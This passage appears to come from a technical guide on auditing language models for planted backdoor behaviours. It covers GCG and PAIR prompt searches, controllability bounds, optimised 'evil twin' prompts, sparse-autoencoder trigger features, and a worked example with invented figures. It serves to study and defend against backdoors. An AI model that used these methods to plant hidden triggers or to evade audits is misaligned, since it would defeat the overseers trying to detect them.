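Sampling new responses shows how often a prompt produces the output, but even a prompt that always works may depend on an accident of wording. The tester can check this by rewording one part of the prompt at a time, as with the variations on "on a clear morning". If the behaviour disappears under paraphrase, that is only weak evidence of a fluke, because a planted trigger may consist of exact words. The tester also has to sample responses to ordinary messages, because a behaviour can survive every paraphrase of a prompt that few users would write.

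To support the claim that training caused the behaviour, the control model needs its own search, because a prompt's failure to transfer proves little. The two searches need equal effort, which takes more than an equal query budget. If the tester copied the target string "A robin was singing" from one of the bird model's responses, GCG starts closer to its goal on the bird model than on the control. Taking the string from a source other than the two models avoids this. The attacker model's instructions need the same care, since they can also favour the bird model if the tester improved them while watching its replies.

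If the control is the original model, a difference could come from any part of the fine-tuning data. A difference from a second control, fine-tuned on the same conversations without the birds, can be attributed to the birds. Even then, fine-tuning may only have brought out a link that the model had learned earlier, as with the owls and acacias.

### How much a strong search can force

A sceptic can object that a strong search forces many outputs from almost any model, so that a successful prompt says more about the search than about the training. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied this question with ideas from control theory. They call an output *reachable* from a given text if some prompt of at most $k$ tokens, placed before that text, makes the model produce the output under greedy decoding. If $R_k(x_0)$ is the set of outputs reachable from text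 $x_0$, the model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a data set when

$$\Pr\big(y \notin R_k(x_0)\big) \leq \epsilon.$$

A small $\epsilon$ means short prompts can force nearly all the outputs in the data set. The researchers tried to make Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B continue Wikipedia excerpts with a chosen token. They used their own greedy method for prompts of up to three tokens and GCG for prompts of four to ten.

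| Chosen next token | Reachable with at most ten prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | Over 97% on all three models |
| One of the 75 that the model found most probable | At least 85% on all three models |
| A token from anywhere in the probability ranking | 46% on Falcon-7B |

These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work. Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

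The experiments covered only single tokens, and a whole sentence is harder to force. But GCG also made Vicuna-7B output most of the exact strings that Zou and colleagues tried, even though nobody had deliberately trained the model to produce them.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove that prompts have limits, at least within one attention layer. Let $Y_x^i$ be the layer's output at position $i$ when it reads only the fixed text. Part of this vector points along the desired output and the rest, $Y_{x,\perp}^i$, is perpendicular to it. The prompt has to cancel the perpendicular part. No prompt of $k$ tokens can do so if, at any position,

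$$\|Y_{x,\perp}^i\| > k\,\gamma_i,$$

where $\gamma_i$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest size that the prompt's vectors may have. The right side grows with $k$, so a longer prompt is harder to rule out. A search with 20 free tokens therefore has far more power to force an output than one with four.

Ease of elicitation is still evidence that a model has the behaviour when the tester compares it with controls. Let $s_f$ be the share of models with the behaviour on which a search succeeds, and $s_c$ the same share for models without it. A success multiplies the odds that the model has the behaviour by $s_f / s_c$. The next table uses invented rates and assumes a 20% probability, before the search, that the model has the behaviour.

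| Search | Success with the behaviour | Success without it | Probability after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 free tokens | 98% | 90% | 21% |
| 4 free tokens | 40% | 5% | 67% |

The stronger search nearly always succeeds, so a success gives the tester almost no information about whether the model has the behaviour. A success with the weaker search is informative, but that search misses most of the models that have the behaviour. A tester can get the benefit of both by recording the shortest prompt that works, or the number of steps before the first success. Limited-parameter fine-tuning applies the same idea to trained parameters instead of prompt tokens.

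Prompt length on one model may, however, reveal little about what that model was inclined to do. When Bhargava and colleagues chose target tokens from anywhere in the model's probability ranking, the ones they could reach needed prompts of about the same length, however probable they had been beforehand. The tester should therefore search for the same target on both models, and for some unrelated targets too. If the bird model needs four tokens to produce a sentence about robins and the original needs eight, while both need eight for a sentence about hats, the difference is specific to birds. If the bird model also needs only four for hats, it is easier to steer in general.

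### What unreadable prompts contain

*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) found that many of GCG's strings act like garbled versions of ordinary requests, even though they look unlike language. The researchers sampled 100 responses to a readable prompt and searched for a string that made those responses as probable as possible. This approximately minimises the KL divergence between the same model's distributions of responses to the two prompts.

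One of the readable prompts was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4 read the 100 responses and guessed that the prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. GCG found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. Responses to the original prompt are typically about 40 times less probable after GCG's string than after the original, and about 270 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. GCG's string is also partly interpretable, since "két" is Hungarian for "two", a detail missing from GPT-4's question.

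On 100 prompts for Vicuna-7B, GCG found a closer match to the original prompt than GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases when it started from that guess, and in 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Penalising unreadable text usually made the match worse. Many of the strings also worked on other models. GPT-4 gave the responses full marks for answering the original prompt in 36% of cases on Claude 3 Haiku and 75% on Gemini Pro. GCG's jailbreak strings transferred much less well in experiments by Meade and colleagues, perhaps because, unlike these strings, they don't spell out an ordinary request.

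An unreadable prompt is not evidence of a hidden behaviour. An unreadable prompt with the same effect as "Mention a bird in your answer" would make the model mention birds, but that would be no more evidence of fine-tuning than the same response to the plain request.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a variant of GCG to find ten-token strings that made a model produce a given continuation word for word. They collected 208 of these strings on Pythia-6.9B, then deleted tokens from each for as long as the continuation stayed the same. About 73% of the strings could lose at least one token, and roughly 20% of all tokens were unnecessary. The search used a fixed string length, so some tokens were probably just filler. The last token was almost never removable. It usually led naturally into the continuation, even when the rest of the string was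 nonsense.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. Half the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, but the average was 303 because some could be replaced by hundreds of unrelated tokens. They call these replaceable tokens fillers. Keywords had only a few substitutes, often with a related meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from a remark about the largest city in Arizona to one about the largest city in Canada.

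Melamed and colleagues had expected many tokens to be irrelevant, but replacing a single token with a placeholder for unknown words generally disturbed the optimised strings more than the readable prompts. This is easier to reconcile with the previous result than it seems, because an average of 303 substitutes out of 10,000 is only 3%, so most replacements changed the output in both experiments. Many different tokens can replace a filler token even though a randomly chosen one usually can't.

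The amount of filler also varies by model. With OLMo-7B, the researchers could remove a token from 60% of strings, compared with 27% for its instruction-tuned version. That was the only instruction-tuned model in the experiment, so it isn't clear how much filler strings for other chat models would contain. Readable prompts also contain unnecessary words. On Pythia-6.9B, the researchers could delete an average of 61% of a prompt's tokens without changing the continuation.

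This is a good reason for testers to prune a string before interpreting it. The keywords that survive pruning also need careful interpretation, because they tend to be related to the continuation. If a string that produces "A robin was singing" contains "dawn" and "choir", those words may be there because they make any model more likely to write about singing birds. Such keywords are better evidence about the response than about the trigger.

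Readable prompts have a different weakness. A prompt that spells out the behaviour, like the ones GEPA wrote for reward hacking, instructs the original model to perform it but doesn't describe how the fine-tuned weights produce it.

### Comparing activations

Two prompts can produce similar responses but different activations inside the model. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, paired readable prompts with optimised strings on 17 open models of up to three billion parameters. At each layer, they trained a sparse probe, which uses only a few of the activations, to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The probes did this with high accuracy, but accuracy was close to chance when both groups consisted of readable prompts.

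An intervention suggested that the optimised strings don't use a separate route, despite this apparent evidence that they do. The researchers set the most distinctive features to zero and counted how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. If the optimised strings relied on a special mechanism in those features, removing them should have changed the predictions more for the strings than for the readable prompts. In most layers, it affected both about equally. The features did matter, since removing them changed the predictions more than removing random ones. Some models showed larger differences in their first and last layers.

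The probes may have picked up fairly superficial differences, because they read the activations at the last token, and optimised strings contain rarer tokens and often end in odd punctuation. The equal effect of the intervention doesn't establish a shared mechanism either, because removing important features could damage the model's predictions for any text.

In the same experiments, Melamed and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into predictions of the next token. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions for the two kinds of prompt were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. Prompts with similar outputs have to look alike in the last layers, so a tester who compared only those layers would see a close match and miss the difference in the middle.

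An instruction and a fine-tune with the same purpose can also change a model differently. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made two sets of six "experts" from each of three models, one set with system prompts and the other with LoRA fine-tuning. Each expert covered an area such as spatial, numerical or social content. They compared how the experts within each set represented the same stories, using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange a set of inputs. The fine-tuned experts were 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart from one another than the prompted ones.

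That figure measures the distance between experts, not the distance of each from the original model, and the models had no planted triggers. It is therefore only indirect evidence that a prompt imitating a fine-tune changes the model less than the fine-tune does. The size of a change is also a poor indicator of what changed. Fine-tunes on altered styles such as pirate English differed from one another nearly four times as much as the experts did, but unlike the experts, they did not match particular brain regions.

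Sourati and colleagues set out to test whether each expert was best at predicting activity in the matching brain region of people who heard or read the same text. On the two story data sets, the prompted spatial experts did better than chance with all three models, while the fine-tuned ones were at chance on average. Yet both kinds of spatial expert had passed behavioural tests, ranking second or third among the six. For numerical content, fine-tuning did better than prompting. Sourati and colleagues conclude that the two methods match the brain comparably well overall, but through different experts. By the same reasoning, a prompt that reproduces the bird model's responses may not reproduce its activations.

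**From comparison to intervention.** Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, provide a useful template for testing what an activation difference does. They gave six language and vision-language models two different instructions about the same material, such as asking whether a picture contains people and then asking how many. Let $h_A(x_i)$ and $h_B(x_i)$ be the activations at one layer for item $x_i$ under the two prompts. The researchers fitted a single map for all items,

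$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i \big\|h_B(x_i) - f(h_A(x_i))\big\|^2.$$

The simplest map adds the same vector to every activation. More flexible maps rotate and rescale the activations, mix their dimensions freely, or pass them through a small neural network. The researchers then gave the model new items with prompt A, replaced the activation at that layer with the mapped version, and checked whether the model answered as if it had received prompt B.

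The simple maps explained much of the change in activations and improved the answers. But only maps that mixed the dimensions came close to grouping the items the way prompt B did. So a map can capture most of the numerical change and still miss part of what the task requires.

For the bird model, a tester could fit a map from the model's activations on plain questions to its activations on the same questions with "on a clear morning" added. If the found prompt works in a similar way, the map should roughly predict the model's activations when that prompt is added to new questions. Before using the map to intervene, the tester should insert the actual activation from a run with the trigger into a run without it. Cheng and Kriegeskorte include this as an upper limit on what a map can achieve. If the actual activation produces no birds, the effect doesn't pass through that layer and position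 alone, so it means little if a map fails there.

### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

The experiments in *LLM Forensics* used Gaperon, a family of English and French models with known planted triggers. The models were trained to switch to French when an English text ends with three invented Latin words, and to German after a different three. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the versions with about one billion and eight billion parameters, then looked for features that responded to the triggers but not to ordinary text or plain requests for a translation. Without the translation requests for comparison, a general French feature could have been mistaken for a trigger feature.

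A feature counted as a detector if it reliably distinguished triggered prompts from the others. A detector also counted as a causal handle if removing it stopped the model from switching language, or if adding it made the model switch without the trigger.

In layer 15 of the larger model, the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds) all contained features that detected the French trigger perfectly. Adding a residual-stream feature to untriggered text produced French 89% of the time, while adding the attention or feed-forward features did so at most 2% of the time. Removing the selected residual-stream features cut French responses to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

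If a found prompt activates the same detector as the trigger, the model may be detecting something similar in both texts. This isn't enough to show that the behaviour has the same cause in both cases, because the detector may have no influence on the response.

Removing features could also stop a behaviour that adding them didn't cause. For the German trigger, removing features at the same layer cut the share of German responses from 92% to zero, but adding them to untriggered text produced almost no German. The researchers suggest that the models had seen too little German for one feature to bring it out. But when they trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, one residual feature switched untriggered prompts to German 93% of the time, which complicates this explanation. That autoencoder distorted the activations so much that the German trigger stopped working before they removed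 any feature, so they couldn't test whether the trigger used that feature.

Features late in the network mostly reflected a choice the model had already made. In the final layer, the best French feature responded to 95% of triggered prompts but also to many others. Adding it hardly ever produced French, and removing the selected features didn't reduce French responses to triggered prompts, which went from 71% to 77%. Any prompt that gets a French response would probably activate such a feature.

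*LLM Forensics* summarises earlier work on the same models, which found that the triggers use the components that the model normally uses to write in another language. A trigger and a plain request for French can therefore use many of the same components. For the bird model, the claim that the found prompt and the trigger use the same components is only interesting if some of those components aren't also used by the plain request "Mention a bird".

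Even a feature that responds only to triggers may respond to more than one of them. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the French and German triggers shared strong detectors in 13 of 27 layers, while in the smaller model they shared none. If a model has several planted behaviours, a found prompt could activate a shared detector without being related to the trigger the tester has in mind.

All these results come from one family of models, with fixed triggers and an output that a simple program can recognise. A behaviour such as flattery may not divide into features so neatly.

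### Searching towards an internal feature

A tester who already knows of a relevant feature can reverse the procedure and search for prompts that move it. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, did this to reduce sycophancy, false answers and a preference for short-term rewards. They averaged a model's activations on examples with the trait and on examples without it, and took the difference as a direction $v$. If $h(x)$ is the activation at the end of prompt $x$, the search maximises

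$$-\frac{\langle h(x), v \rangle}{\|h(x)\|},$$

so it favours prompts that point the activation away from the trait. This version is called RESGA. The other version, SAEGA, builds $v$ from the 20 autoencoder features that differ most between the two sets of examples. Both use EPO, the evolutionary search from ContextBench.

The table shows how often three models agreed with the user's stated opinion in a multiple-choice test of sycophancy.

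| Added prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| From GCG, aimed at the answers | 55.8% | 73.5% | 58.7% |
| From RESGA | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| From SAEGA | 49.8% | 50.0% | 70.7% |
| From RESGA's search with a random direction | 74.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the choice of direction matters. But on Gemma, GCG reduced sycophancy more than either internal search.

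A prompt optimised for an internal target may still work through a shortcut. The sycophantic answer often had the label A, and some prompts, mainly RESGA's, contained the letter B. Saini and colleagues think the model became more likely to copy that letter. They treat a score of 50% as perfect neutrality, but a model that ignored the opinions and picked letters at random would also score about 50%. A simple check would be to swap the labels and see whether the prompt still reduces sycophancy. SAEGA's prompts gave better signs that the content of the answers had changed, because they made words such as "However" more likely and "Agree" less likely.

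Most of the effective prompts were unreadable. Starting the search from a sensible instruction made them more readable. For example, the search changed "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary" to "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet", and the sycophancy score fell from 69% to 56%.

The same kind of search can show what a single autoencoder feature responds to, as in the ADAPT experiments. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts in a data set that activate it most strongly, which can mislead them if the relevant pattern is rare in that data set. A search can construct a text that activates the feature more strongly, and a fluency penalty makes that text easier to read.

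For someone studying a planted behaviour, the main gain is a finer signal. "On a grey morning" may partly activate a feature for the trigger even if it produces no birds, so the search can compare prompts when every response scores zero. If the search finds text that activates the feature strongly but produces no birds, the feature probably only detects the trigger. If other prompts produce birds without activating the feature, the model has another way of producing the behaviour. However, the tester needs labelled examples first, as with ContextBench's probe for audit logs.

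### The bird model through all four claims

Suppose a PAIR search on the bird model returns the prompt "It's first light. What should I pack?" The tester doesn't yet know that the trigger is "on a clear morning". The numbers below are invented.

To test the output claim, the tester samples 50 fresh responses, and 31 contain a bird. The prompt's success rate is therefore about 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 74%.

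To test the tendency claim, the tester writes ten paraphrases that mention an early start and ten that leave out the time of day, then samples ten responses to each. The first group produces 55 birds in 100 responses, and the second produces none. The tester also runs 5,000 ordinary user messages. Sixty mention the early morning, and 33 of the responses to those mention a bird unprompted, compared with three of the responses to the other 4,940. The model does tend to mention birds on ordinary inputs, but only when the user mentions the early morning.

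To show that training caused the tendency, the tester also has to test the original model, which produces no birds in 50 responses to the found prompt. The tester then runs ten fresh PAIR searches on each model, with the same instructions, judge and budget. Eight succeed on the bird model and one on the original. If searches were equally likely to succeed on both models, a gap at least this large in the bird model's favour would occur about 0.3% of the time. Ten more searches on a control model fine-tuned without the birds also produce one success. These results are good evidence that the birds in the training conversations created the tendency or brought out one that already existed.

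To test the route claim, the tester needs to know the trigger. Suppose a copy of the training data turns up and shows that the trigger is "on a clear morning". The tester then finds a group of features in the middle layers that respond to this phrase but not to ordinary questions or direct requests for a bird. Removing these features from the model's activations gives these results.

| Prompt | Responses with a bird | After removing the trigger's features | After removing as many random features |
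|---|---|---|---|
| "I leave on a clear morning. What should I pack?" | 95% | 6% | 94% |
| "It's first light. What should I pack?" | 62% | 9% | 60% |
| "What should I pack? Mention a bird." | 98% | 97% | 98% |

The found prompt and the trigger both lose most of their effect while the direct request keeps working, which supports the idea that the first two share a route inside the model. If the second row had stayed near 60%, the found prompt would have a separate route, even though the same training produced both effects. If all three rows had fallen, the features would probably be ones the model uses for writing about birds in general.

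A tester who doesn't know the trigger can still check whether the found prompt works through the weights that fine-tuning changed. One way is to restore the original weights a few layers at a time and sample responses after each change. If birds disappear from the responses only when the tester restores layers 10 to 14, the found prompt depends on changes in those layers. This wouldn't show whether the unknown trigger depends on them too.
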